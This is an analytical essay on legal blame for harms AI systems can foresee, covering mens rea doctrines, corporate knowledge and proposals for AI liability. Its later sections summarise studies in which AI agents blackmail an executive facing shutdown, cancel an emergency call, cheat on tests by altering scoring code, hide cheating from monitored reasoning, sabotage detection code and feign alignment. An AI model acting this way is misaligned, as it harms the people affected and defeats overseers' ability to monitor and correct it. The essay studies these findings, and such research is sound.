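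A German case from 1955 shows what acceptance means. Two men planned to make an acquaintance unconscious and rob him. They considered strangling him with a leather belt but realised that this might kill him, so they decided to hit him with a sandbag instead. The sandbag burst, they used the belt after all, and he died. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that they had killed him intentionally. They would much rather he had lived, but when the safer method failed, they accepted his death as a possible result of the robbery. Under *Woollin*, foreseeing a possible death would not be enough to show an intention to kill.

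Common-law recklessness and *dolus eventualis* both require the person to recognise the risk, but recklessness also depends on whether the risk was justified, while *dolus eventualis* depends on the person's attitude to it. Suppose two companies release the same recommender after the same warning about sleep loss. Managers at one write that some users will suffer and the revenue is worth it. Managers at the other write that they are sure users will manage their own time. If neither has a good reason for taking the risk, a common-law court could find both reckless. A German court applying *dolus eventualis* might find that only the first group accepted the harm, although it could disbelieve the second group's optimism if the danger was obvious.

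A recommender with a penalty for lost sleep resembles the robbers in that it scores best when the viewer watches for three hours and still sleeps, but goes ahead when it can't have both. Without the penalty, nothing in its objective corresponds to accepting a harm. If courts inferred acceptance from an agent's calculations, developers would again have a reason to leave harms out of the objective. An outside standard of justification doesn't create that incentive, because it applies whether or not the objective includes the harm.

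### When no one made a prediction

Knowledge, recklessness and *dolus eventualis* all require someone to have foreseen the harm, at least as a possibility. A model-free learner predicts nothing, and its developer may never have considered that it could cause the harm. Negligence applies to people who should have foreseen a harm but did not. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure can also be applied to such people, as they do with the doctor who did not read the drug's warning.

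In ordinary civil cases, a claimant need only show that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have. Under the Model Penal Code, negligence can be a crime only if the defendant failed to notice a substantial and unjustifiable risk and that failure was a gross deviation from reasonable care. Most serious offences require a higher level of fault than even this, so negligence will more often lead to compensation than to punishment.

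The American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known test for reasonable care in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose and sank. He compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of the harm multiplied by its seriousness. If the burden is smaller, failing to take the precaution is negligent. Unlike the degree of blameworthiness, this calculation includes the seriousness of the harm. It also doesn't depend on the agent's mental state, so a court can apply it to the designer of a system that makes no predictions.

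Applying the standard to the system itself is harder. Jurors know roughly what a reasonable person would notice from their own similar experiences, but they don't know what a reasonable algorithm would notice. Ashton discusses the legal scholar Abbott's proposal to compare an algorithm with what the technology of the time can do, which would require expert evidence. Abbott also considers holding human drivers and autonomous vehicles to a single standard. As the vehicles improved, ordinary human driving would begin to count as negligent. That might save lives on the roads, but Ashton doubts that a similar rule would bring comparable benefits in financial trading, where human traders could lose their jobs.

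Some people make no prediction because they do not want to know the answer. Courts can treat this wilful blindness as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a manufacturer copied a competitor's deep fryer and asked a lawyer to check for patents, but did not tell him that it had copied the design. The US Supreme Court held that defendants are wilfully blind if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it, and that the manufacturer met both requirements.

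A company may therefore be wilfully blind if it suspects that its recommender harms users and cancels the study that would reveal the harm. If it never wondered whether the recommender harmed users, it is not wilfully blind, although it may be negligent. Ashton notes that prosecutors in environmental cases have used the doctrine against company officers who tried to protect themselves by delegating responsibility to subordinates. How courts establish what the company itself knew is a separate matter.

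Under the Model Penal Code, awareness of a high probability can replace knowledge of an existing fact, but not knowledge that a harm will result. A company that avoids finding out whether its recommender favours addictive videos can therefore count as knowing that it does. The prosecution would still have to prove that the company was practically certain the videos would harm someone, or else rely on recklessness.

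### One user in a thousand

When many people use an AI product, it is harder to separate knowledge from risk. Suppose tests show that a recommender gives each user a 0.1% chance of developing insomnia severe enough to need treatment. Any particular user will probably be fine. But if the company releases the recommender to a million people, it should expect about 1,000 victims, though it cannot tell in advance who they will be.

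| Users | Expected victims | Chance of at least one victim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | Almost 100% |

The table assumes that one user's insomnia has no effect on another's. Ashton makes the same general point about automation, that harm which is very unlikely on any one occasion can become almost certain after enough repetitions.

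The results of the formal tests depend on how one describes the outcome. The probability that a particular user develops insomnia is far below Ashton's threshold, but the probability that at least one user does is far above it. Likewise, if the company could prevent the insomnia without any loss, its degree of blameworthiness is 0.001 for a particular user's insomnia and almost 1 for the outcome that at least one user develops it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow any combination of events to count as an outcome, so their formula gives no reason to prefer either description.

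The answer also depends on what counts as the action. The recommender makes a separate choice for each user, each with a small risk of harm, while the company makes a single decision to release the product, which is practically certain to hurt people. The company could therefore have knowledge of the harm even if each of the system's choices involved only a risk.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a similar problem, in which fishermen together destroy a fish stock. Each fisherman's degree of blame is low, because the stock would probably have collapsed whatever he did. If the group is treated as a single agent, its degree of blame is close to 1. The case for treating a million recommendations together is stronger, because one company controls them all.

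The Model Penal Code's wording seems to support calling this knowledge. The company is practically certain that its conduct will cause injuries, and the definition does not require it to know the victims' names. Someone who plants a bomb in a crowded market does not know them either. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal reached a similar conclusion about *dolus eventualis* in 2015, when it convicted the athlete Oscar Pistorius of murder. He had fired four shots through a closed toilet door and killed his girlfriend, but said he thought an intruder was inside. The court held that he must have foreseen that whoever was behind the door might die, and that the person's identity did not matter.

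The legal scholar Kenneth Simons resists this conclusion in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012). He distinguishes knowing that an activity will harm someone or other, which he calls statistical knowledge, from knowing that an act will harm a particular person. He thinks people with only statistical knowledge are ordinarily much less culpable, and often not culpable at all. A firm that builds enough skyscrapers can predict that some workers will die in accidents, but few people would say that it knowingly kills them. The commentary to the American Law Institute's third *Restatement of Torts* similarly recommends using the substantial-certainty test only when the defendant knows that he will harm a particular person, or someone in a small group in one area.

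It is hard to explain exactly what makes statistical knowledge different. The victims' anonymity cannot be the whole explanation, because the market bomber's victims are anonymous too. The small risk to each person cannot be the whole explanation either. Someone who fires into a stand of 1,000 spectators, certain of killing exactly one, surely kills knowingly, even though he may expose each of them to only a 0.1% risk.

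The shooter has no justification, whereas buildings are useful and their builders can take precautions. But this might not be the only difference between them, because causing death with statistical knowledge also seems to require a weaker justification than causing it with ordinary knowledge. Most people accept a large construction project on which a few workers will probably die, but they would not let the builders pour concrete over a trapped worker to keep the same project on schedule. If statistical knowledge counted as ordinary knowledge, every large project would need a justification strong enough for the second case. Simons therefore has a good reason to keep the categories apart, even if the boundary between them is unclear.

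The company can still be reckless if it has only statistical knowledge, since it is aware of the risk. Recklessness then depends on whether the risk was justified, and the number of users may not affect that. Suppose a change to the recommender would remove the risk at a cost of £1 per user. The company would pay £1,000 for each case of insomnia prevented, whether it had a thousand users or a million. If refusing to pay that is grossly unreasonable for a large company, it is grossly unreasonable for a small one, although only the large company can be almost certain that someone will suffer. If the precaution has a fixed cost, however, the larger company has a weaker excuse for not paying. A £500,000 redesign costs £500,000 per expected case prevented with a thousand users, but only £500 with a million.

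An average risk can also hide people whom the company could identify. The same 1,000 expected victims might come from 2,000 users who each have a 50% risk, while the other 998,000 have none. A recommender that predicts individual behaviour may be able to pick out those users, perhaps from how late they watch. A 50% risk is far harder to justify than a 0.1% risk, though it is still not practical certainty, and the company could protect those users without changing the product for anyone else. If managers suspect that such a group exists and tell their analysts not to look for it, they can no longer rely on the average, because they are deliberately avoiding finding out.

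## Can an AI system itself know of a harm, disregard it or be blamed?

The habit-forming recommender's model predicts that its viewer will lose sleep. If a person predicted this and went ahead, a court would say that he knew about the harm. Whether software can know of a harm depends on what counts as knowing. On a functional view, a system knows of a harm if it holds the information in a form that can affect what it does or reports, so the recommender may well know. On a stricter view, only a conscious being can know or disregard anything, and most lawyers who write about AI assume that no current system is conscious.

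Blame requires more than knowledge. On Duff's account, holding someone responsible for a harm means demanding a justification or an excuse, which makes little sense unless that person could have treated the harm as a reason to stop. A smoke alarm registers a fire but is not answerable for it. An AI system could likewise know of a harm in the functional sense without being open to blame.

### Punishing the system

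Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether the criminal law could punish an AI system directly. They focus on the responsibility gap, where nobody behind the system is identifiably guilty, and call such cases Hard AI Crime. The main objection is that a machine is not eligible for punishment. It lacks the mental states that most offences require, so a court would have to ignore part of the crime's definition to convict it. It also cannot weigh reasons, so it cannot have the kind of culpability that criminal law exists to condemn.

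Abbott and Sarch offer three answers. The first is to extend the rule in company law that lets courts attribute an employee's state of mind to a corporation. If the recommender's engineers knew about the sleep loss, the recommender would count as knowing too. But prosecutors could then charge the engineers themselves, and in a Hard AI Crime there may be no one with a guilty mind to attribute to the AI.

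The second answer is strict liability, under which a legislature could make it an offence for an AI system to cause certain harms, whatever it predicted. Duff objects to such offences for human defendants because they condemn innocent people as wrongdoers. Abbott and Sarch think this would not be an injustice to a machine that has no feelings or interests. But they concede that convictions without culpability might weaken the condemnation that a criminal verdict expresses, and condemnation was one of the reasons for punishing AI.

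Their third and most speculative answer is to define intention, knowledge and recklessness for machines and have courts apply the definitions with the help of experts. Culpability would mean showing too little regard for interests that the law protects, which is how many theorists already understand it in people. On this standard, a recommender with no penalty for sleep loss is more culpable than one with a penalty of 1, because it gives the viewer's health no weight. Developers would therefore gain nothing by leaving the harm out of the objective. But the developer chooses that weight. Once a court had found that the developer set it too low, it is hard to see what the court would add by finding that the recommender cared too little about sleep.

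Abbott and Sarch argue that there is a coherent case for punishing AI, but that punishing it would require radical legal changes and might have serious drawbacks. They prefer modest changes to the criminal laws that apply to people, perhaps with wider civil liability.

### Doing without the system's state of mind

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) avoid the question of what a system knows. They propose that the law presume an AI program intends any reasonably foreseeable result of its conduct. Where a claim against a human would require purpose, knowledge or recklessness, they would ask instead whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program acted reasonably. The recommender would therefore count as intending the sleep loss, and the company would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions.

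Ayres and Balkin argue that the law considers people's states of mind mainly to protect their freedom. In the United States, for example, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Without that rule, people might be afraid to criticise the powerful. A program has no such fear, so if a language model invents a list of crimes and attributes them to a real person, Ayres and Balkin would examine how carefully its designers chose the training data, built filters and tested the product.

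Their presumption of intention is broader than the substantial-certainty rule they cite for it, because a foreseeable consequence may be unlikely. Someone who drives to work can foresee a crash, but nobody would presume that she intends one. The presumption also makes little difference to liability, which on their account depends on whether the designers took reasonable care. That standard suits defamation and copyright, their two examples, better than serious crime, because convicting a developer of murder for unreasonable design would punish negligence as if it were an intention to kill.

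Gervais and Nay think the law can go on using intention, so long as nobody mistakes it for a report on the system's inner life. Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, point out that courts infer intention from conduct and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. They would treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, such as enforcing a contract, after considering five factors:

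- how independently the system acts
- how persistently it pursues a goal
- whether its design invites people to rely on it
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- how risky the setting is

They support the factors with two experiments. In 50 trials, an agent had to build a working web server while software went missing, permissions failed and files became corrupted. It kept changing its methods but never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up. In 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence, agents claimed budget limits and costs that were not in their instructions. An AI coding tool, Claude Code, designed and ran both experiments and first evaluated the results, all with little human steering, so the experiments need to be repeated independently.

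The results, even if they hold up, concern only goals and means. An agent that works around every obstacle to build a server is probably trying to build a server, but its persistence is no evidence about a harm it causes on the way. None of the five factors is about whether the system predicted such a harm. For a foreseen side effect, Gervais and Nay ask whether the people involved were reckless in releasing the system. They deny that the system itself is "a candidate for blame".

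### Stand-ins for a guilty mind

Two proposals from 2026 use a system's design and behaviour as substitutes for mental states. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose that courts treat the system's goals as a substitute for intention and its ability to predict outcomes as a substitute for foresight, and use its safety features to judge whether anyone took due care. The findings count as evidence against the people who built and used the system. A reward function that rewards a system for evading copyright protection is direct evidence that its makers intended infringement. A goal of maximising engagement at all costs, with foreseeable harm to users, suggests recklessness or negligence.

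This treats side effects much as the criminal law does. The recommender's objective does not mention sleep, so it is no evidence that anyone aimed to keep the viewer awake. But the recommender can predict the lost sleep, and Mukherjee and Chang argue that a developer cannot credibly call an outcome unforeseeable when its own product could predict it. They compare the developer to a drug company whose clinical data predicted a side effect.

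The comparison works if the engineers could have read the prediction before release. It is weaker if the recommender first makes the prediction months later, about one viewer, in a log that nobody opens. The company may have been careless not to look, but it did not know about the prediction. Mukherjee and Chang also count what a language model has absorbed from its training data. A model trained on much of the internet has absorbed something about almost every way of hurting people. If all of that counted as the developer's knowledge, almost every harm would be foreseen, and the test would no longer separate the risks the developer should have acted on from the rest.

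*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes a numerical score for AI systems. Evaluators would rate a system from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition (whether it starts things by itself), temporal commitment (whether it sticks to a plan) and coherence. The average places the system at one of five levels, and higher levels call for closer human oversight. If a developer shortens how far ahead a system plans, so that it anticipates fewer consequences, its foresight rating could fall. With the other ratings unchanged, that would lower its average and could move it to a level that calls for less oversight.

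| Design | Purpose | Foresight | Volition | Commitment | Coherence | Average | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long planning | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.2 | 3 |
| Short planning | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.6 | 2 |

The second system falls to a level with lighter oversight, although it pursues its goal just as persistently and foresees less of the damage. Chiappetta and Mahari list shallower planning among the ways to lower a score. They also advise designers to check the separate ratings and restrict long-running tasks where foresight is poor, which would catch this case if evaluators followed the advice. The score also describes the system in general, so a court cannot tell from a foresight rating of 4 whether the recommender foresaw a particular viewer's insomnia. Chiappetta and Mahari describe their test as a proposal that nobody has yet validated.

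### Agents that name the harm first

Language model agents often write out their reasoning before they act, so researchers can check whether an agent mentions a harm and then causes it. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic's researchers gave 16 models from several companies control of email accounts at fictional firms. In the best-known scenario, the agent reads that an executive plans to shut it down that afternoon and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

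Some models identified an action as wrong before taking it. Grok 3 Beta, for instance, wrote that blackmail was risky and unethical but might be the most effective option. In a more extreme scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen, and most of the models cancelled the automatic call for help in at least some runs. The researchers designed these scenarios to leave few other options, and said they had seen no such behaviour in real use.

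By Ward's test, though, these harms were means rather than side effects, because the agent threatened the executive and left him in the server room in order to stay in operation. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can represent an act as wrong and still do it. Agents under pressure to meet a target are a closer example of harm as a side effect. Suppose an agent that schedules lorries falsifies the drivers' rest records to hit a delivery target. The false records are a means of hitting the target, but a crash caused by a tired driver would be a side effect.

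In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models in 40 scenarios with targets of this general kind. They reported that the models broke ethical, legal or safety constraints at rates from 1.3% to 71.4%, with nine of the models between 30% and 50%. When they later showed the models what the agents had done, the models often judged it unethical. A model that can judge an action unethical in a separate conversation has the relevant information, but it may not have used that information when it acted.

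METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, found something similar with OpenAI's o3 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). The model cheated in about 30% of runs on one set of research tasks, for example by tampering with the code that timed its program, but in 0.7% of runs on a larger set of software tasks. METR suggested this might be because o3 could see the full scoring code in the first set. After one such episode, METR asked o3 ten times whether its behaviour matched what the user wanted, and it answered no every time. It had the information needed to recognise the cheating, though again METR asked only afterwards.

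### Whether the written reasoning is the real reason

When a model writes "this is unethical", it has described the wrong and can use that description in what it does next. This is close to awareness in the functional sense. The written statement is weaker evidence of motive, because the model may have chosen its action by some other process and written the reasoning to fit.

Anthropic's blackmail experiment provides some evidence that a model's written reasoning affects what it does. When researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. A common cause could still explain both the reasoning and the behaviour. To rule that out, someone would have to edit the reasoning midway and see whether the behaviour changed.

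An agent whose reasoning never mentions a harm may still have used information about it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. They also trained models in environments where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of the questions, but in most of the environments they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

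Training can teach a model to leave its plans out of its written reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. With enough of this training, the model stopped writing about cheating but kept doing it. A company could produce the same result unintentionally by training its agents to sound responsible. If courts treated written reasoning as the main proof of a system's knowledge, companies would also have a motive to train agents to hide what they know. Written reasoning that mentions a harm is therefore much stronger evidence that the system knew of it than silence is evidence that it didn't.

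Current agents can sometimes identify a harm and act anyway, which outwardly resembles recklessness. The Model Penal Code requires *conscious* disregard, however, and transcripts cannot establish whether an agent's disregard is conscious. They are better evidence of whether agents respond to reasons. Anthropic found that an explicit instruction not to harm people or misuse personal information made blackmail less common but did not eliminate it. This suggests that agents have some responsiveness to reasons, which a simple device such as a smoke alarm lacks. But it is doubtful that an agent can be blamed if it acts on a reason in one run and ignores it in an identical run, because it is unclear whether the agent has any settled attitude to be blamed for.

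### How people judge

Most people use the word "intentional" for some side effects as well as for goals and means. Joshua Knobe showed this in *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003) by telling a story to 78 people in a Manhattan park. A vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits and harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about the environment and wants as much profit as he can get. The company starts the programme, and the environment suffers.

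Most participants (82%) said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. When other participants heard the same story, except that the programme would help the environment, only 23% said that he helped it intentionally. The chairman's goal and his indifference are the same in both versions. The Many Labs 2 project (2018) replicated the result with almost 8,000 people in many countries. It found a difference of about 1.75 standard deviations between the two versions, which is unusually large for psychology.

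Knobe took this to show that moral judgement affects whether people call an action intentional. Duff's distinction offers another reading, in which the chairman caused the harm intentionally, though he did not intend it, because it was a reason against the programme and he went ahead anyway. The help was not a reason against the programme, so he did not cause it intentionally. On either reading, the public is unlikely to accept "it was only a side effect" as an excuse from a chairman. The habit-forming recommender is in much the same position, since it maximises viewing and gives the harm no weight.

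Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer tested whether people extend such judgements to machines. In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), they gave 513 participants a story about a person, a company or a robot that knowingly runs a risk of serious harm. Participants judged the three agents' actions about equally wrong and the agents about equally blameworthy, and they attributed similar knowledge to each. They could also say that the robot "knew" only in a manner of speaking, but they were mostly unwilling to do so. Participants blamed the robot less when the harm happened than when it did not. Stuart and Kneer suggest that people sense the danger of letting the responsible humans escape blame.

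*Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021) describes an experiment in which 347 participants read about AI systems of differing abilities that risked poisoning people with a new fertiliser. The more sophisticated the system, the more readily participants said it had recognised the risk, the more they blamed it, and the less they tended to blame its human user.

Lima, Cha and colleagues surveyed 3,559 people for *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021). Participants wanted to punish automated agents even though they attributed little or no mental state to them. They also doubted that punishment would deter the agents or give them what they deserved, and they did not want AI systems to own assets that could be used to pay a fine. Stuart and Kneer's participants may have been more willing to say that a machine knew of a risk because they had just read that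 it could calculate one. Both sets of studies show that people will blame or punish a machine, but not that they are right to do so.

### Blaming the machine and letting its makers go

Punishing an AI system could be useful even if the system doesn't deserve it. Abbott and Sarch suggest that destroying a harmful system would cost its owner money and encourage others to build safer ones. Punishment might also satisfy victims. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, warn of a "satisfaction gap" if the law's treatment of AI, with or without punishment, falls short of what the public expects.

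Neither benefit depends on making the system the defendant. A fine on the owner deters at least as well, and a court can match it to the harm, whereas deleting a system costs the owner only what the system was worth, and perhaps almost nothing if the company has kept a copy. As for satisfaction, Abbott and Sarch themselves liken punishment meant to placate angry victims to giving in to mob justice. There is also little sign that present systems would respond to a threat of punishment. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts more generally that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on AI agents as they do on human ones.

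The greater worry is that making the system liable would shield the people who should be liable. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested exploring a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots, which could make them responsible for damage they cause. Critics whom Mukherjee and Chang discuss reply that such a person would be a "legal black hole", since nobody can imprison it and it owns only what its makers give it. Suppose a company sets up its recommender as a separate legal person with £1 million of insurance, and the recommender causes £10 million of harm. Unless the victims can also sue the company, £9 million of that harm goes uncompensated.

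Supporters of legal personhood point out that corporations raise the same problem and the law copes with it. Shruti Rajagopalan identifies a weakness in this comparison in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). Nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to companies, temples and rivers, have always acted through human officeholders, whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may act without any such person. She concludes that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that the real question is enforcement.

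Gervais and Nay also reject personhood, but they argue that ascribing nothing to the system is also risky. If the law treats an agent's conduct as an accident, each person involved can point to the agent's autonomy. The developer can say it did not choose the action, the business that deployed the agent can say it did not foresee the action, and the user can say they only typed a request. Treating the conduct as intentional and then attributing it to those people removes that excuse. Mukherjee and Chang similarly describe their framework as a fiction that courts can look through, unlike a corporation, which can shield its owners from the victim's claims.

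This is persuasive as long as liability always extends beyond the system to the people or company behind it. In the insurance example, a finding that the recommender predicted the harm helps the victims if it is evidence against the company, but hurts them if the recommender is the only defendant. The proposals of Gervais and Nay and of Mukherjee and Chang use such findings against the company, so the objection that ascribing fault to a system shields its makers does not apply to these proposals as a matter of law.

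If participants in Kneer and Stuart's experiment blame the user less once they hear that a system recognised a risk, jurors may also blame a company less, whatever the judge tells them about attribution. The effect could be much smaller at trial, because the experiment used a short story about a user, while jurors would hear days of evidence about how the company designed its product. A lawyer for the victims can make this less likely by telling the jury that the software calculated a 99% chance of harm and that the company could have read the figure, without saying that the software knew.

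## When are developers to blame for side effects they could predict?

Developers make their main decisions about an AI agent long before it harms anyone. They choose its objective, the tasks it trains on, the program that scores it and the safeguards around it. They cannot know then which viewer will lose sleep or whose files the agent will delete, but they may know a lot about the kinds of things that go wrong.

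Reward hacking is the best-documented kind of predictable side effect. An agent hacks its reward when it scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. For example, a coding agent rewarded for passing tests can look up the answers the tests expect and write a program that returns them, instead of one that works. The agent intends to pass the tests. If a customer later relies on the program and it fails, the customer's loss is a side effect that neither the agent nor the developer intended. Whether the developer is to blame depends on what it could predict and what it did in response.

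### The kind of harm and the particular event

Suppose a hospital uses such an agent to write a program that calculates drug doses. The agent makes the program return the expected answers for the ten patients in the test file, and the eleventh patient gets an overdose. Before release, the developer knew that agents trained this way exploit their tests, but it had never heard of the hospital.

The developer was not practically certain that anyone would get an overdose, so it did not cause this one knowingly. Carelessness requires less than practical certainty. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps around an open manhole in an Edinburgh street. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the paraffin vapour exploded and burned him badly. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but the House of Lords found the workmen at fault because it was obvious that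 a child might burn himself on a lamp.

A year later, the Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*. A cover slipped into a vat of extremely hot liquid, which erupted a minute or two later and burned a worker. The employer could have foreseen a splash, but nobody then knew that the cover would react to the heat. The judges treated the eruption as a different kind of accident from a splash. Both victims were burned by an obviously dangerous source of heat, so the results depended heavily on how broadly the judges described the kind of harm.

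The same problem arises with AI, where "the system may behave unexpectedly" describes almost any accident and "the program will miscalculate the eleventh patient's dose" describes only one. A sensible test is whether the developer could have used the description to choose a precaution. The only precaution a developer could draw from the vague warning is not to build the agent. But a developer who knows that agents exploit the tests they can see has a reason to hide some of the tests and to warn customers to do the same, even without knowing anything about the hospital. Developers can therefore be blamed for omitting a precaution only if they foresaw enough to identify it, but they need not have foreseen the particular event.

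The developer also needs a rough idea of how likely the harm is, since this affects whether the risk is justified. A developer can know that agents exploit tests without knowing whether they do so in one task in a thousand or in half of them.

### What developers have learned about reward hacking

Ashton took the computer scientists' definition of a side effect from the 2016 list of AI safety problems, which already included reward hacking. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that reward hacking, which researchers once regarded as a theoretical curiosity, has become a systemic risk rather than a collection of local bugs.

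In the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* (2025), a report on the model's testing and risks, Anthropic disclosed that the model sometimes passed tests by returning the expected values or altering the tests. The company traced this to reward hacking during training and released the model with partial remedies. Three months later, it reported that its next models hard-coded answers about two-thirds less often on average. Anthropic therefore knew about this behaviour and could reduce it.

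*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often AI agents cheat on programming tasks. It alters the tests for existing tasks to contradict the instructions, for instance by requiring a program to report that 7 is not prime, so any agent that passes must have cheated. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks that involved fixing bugs in large projects, but on only 2.9% of the self-contained puzzles. A developer who tested GPT-5 only on the puzzles would have badly underestimated the risk of cheating.

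Some precautions took little effort. On another set of puzzles, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under a stricter one with instructions to stop and report faulty tests. On the bug-fixing tasks, an option to hand the problem to a human cut its cheating from 54% to 9%. But OpenAI's o3 still cheated on 33% of the puzzles under the stricter prompt, and the option to hand over reduced Claude Opus 4.1's cheating much less, so a developer has to check that a precaution works on its own model.

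*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used 30 longer tasks that an agent could complete honestly, up to building the core of an operating system. It compared each agent's results on visible tests with its results on hidden tests that combined the same features. Every leading agent did about as well as possible on the visible tests, but there were still gaps between visible and hidden results, and these were larger for smaller models. Zhong and colleagues, however, generally found more cheating in more capable models. The two findings may be compatible, because a program can also fail a hidden test through an honest mistake, and smaller models probably make more of those.

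The rate also depends on how customers use the agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model, worked on programming problems with a faulty test. The instructions forbade cheating. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams whose instructions added that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. The rate was 94% among agents that then saw a teammate's accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated.

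A customer could easily write that sentence about acceptance without realising its effect. A developer who knows the effect has a reason to warn customers, even if they can't predict which customers will write the sentence.

### From cheating on tests to sabotage

A harder question is whether a developer who foresees cheating should also foresee worse behavior. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a model about ways to cheat on tests, then trained it on coding tasks that they knew it could exploit, taken from Anthropic's own training. The model learned to cheat, as they expected.

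The model also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. In about half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, its private reasoning showed that it was pretending to share its developers' aims. Ordinary safety training improved its behaviour in conversation but not in many tasks where it acted as an agent.

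The researchers also found that when they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but its other misconduct fell by 75–90%. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an attempt to get the same protection by training models on documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The models seemed to accept this, but after learning to cheat they became significantly more misaligned on other tests than models that had been told this in their prompts. A developer who replaces one safeguard with a similar one therefore can't assume that the new one will work.

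These experiments show that the spread can happen. They don't show how often it happens in ordinary training, because Anthropic's researchers deliberately supplied knowledge of the cheats and tasks that rewarded them. Seeing a cheat has less consistent effects. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen none. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In a separate experiment with networks of 256 agents, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

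What developers should foresee therefore depends on the date. In 2023, developers who trained agents on exploitable tests could foresee faulty programs but had little specific reason to expect sabotage. Since November 2025, developers who train agents this way have had a reason to test for sabotage before release.

### What a company knows

Companies release most AI agents, and the knowledge needed to predict a side effect may be spread across several employees. Suppose an engineer at the coding company knows that the agent exploits tests, a sales manager knows that hospitals are buying it, and a third employee knows that the tool for catching faked results does not work on medical software. Together they know enough to predict the danger to patients, but no single employee does.

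Courts disagree about when a company knows what its employees know. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords attributed to a company only the acts and state of mind of the senior people who direct it, so a shop manager's fault was not Tesco's. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed jurors to add together what different employees knew, so the bank knew a whole reporting rule if one employee knew part of it and others knew the rest. But in 2010, another appeals court rejected the use of employees' combined knowledge to prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims.

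Combining what each employee knew is more convincing as a reason to blame the way the company was organised than as a reason to say the company itself knew. The three employees may each have behaved reasonably. But the company decided who reported to whom, and it could have required someone to compare the engineer's results with the customer list before approving a sale.

Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes to measure what a company can find out, rather than what is in anyone's head. Each method of checking a fact gets a score:

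$$s = \frac{1}{1 + T/\tau} \times (1 - \varepsilon)$$

*T* is the time the check takes, *τ* is a reference time that suits the context, and *ε* is the probability that the check gives a wrong answer. The company's score for a fact is the score of its best available method, and the company counts as able to know the fact if that score reaches a threshold.

Suppose the company behind the habit-forming recommender could compare its viewing logs with a sleep survey in two hours, with a 5% chance of error. If the reference time is 24 hours, the score is 0.92 × 0.95, or about 0.88. That is above a threshold of 0.8, so the company could have known about the sleep loss. Perrier then distinguishes the legal categories by what the company did with the methods it had.

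| Category | What the company did | The recommender company |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | It ran a reliable check. | An analyst made the comparison and found the sleep loss. |
| Constructive knowledge (what it should have known) | It had a good check available but did not run it. | Nobody thought to make the comparison. |
| Wilful blindness | It suspected the truth and deliberately avoided a cheap, reliable check. | A manager suspected sleep loss and told the analyst not to look. |
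| Recklessness | It relied on a check despite clear evidence that the check was unreliable. | Managers relied on a survey that they knew missed most cases. |
| Negligence | It failed to maintain systems that could discover important risks. | The company had no way to check for any effect on health. |

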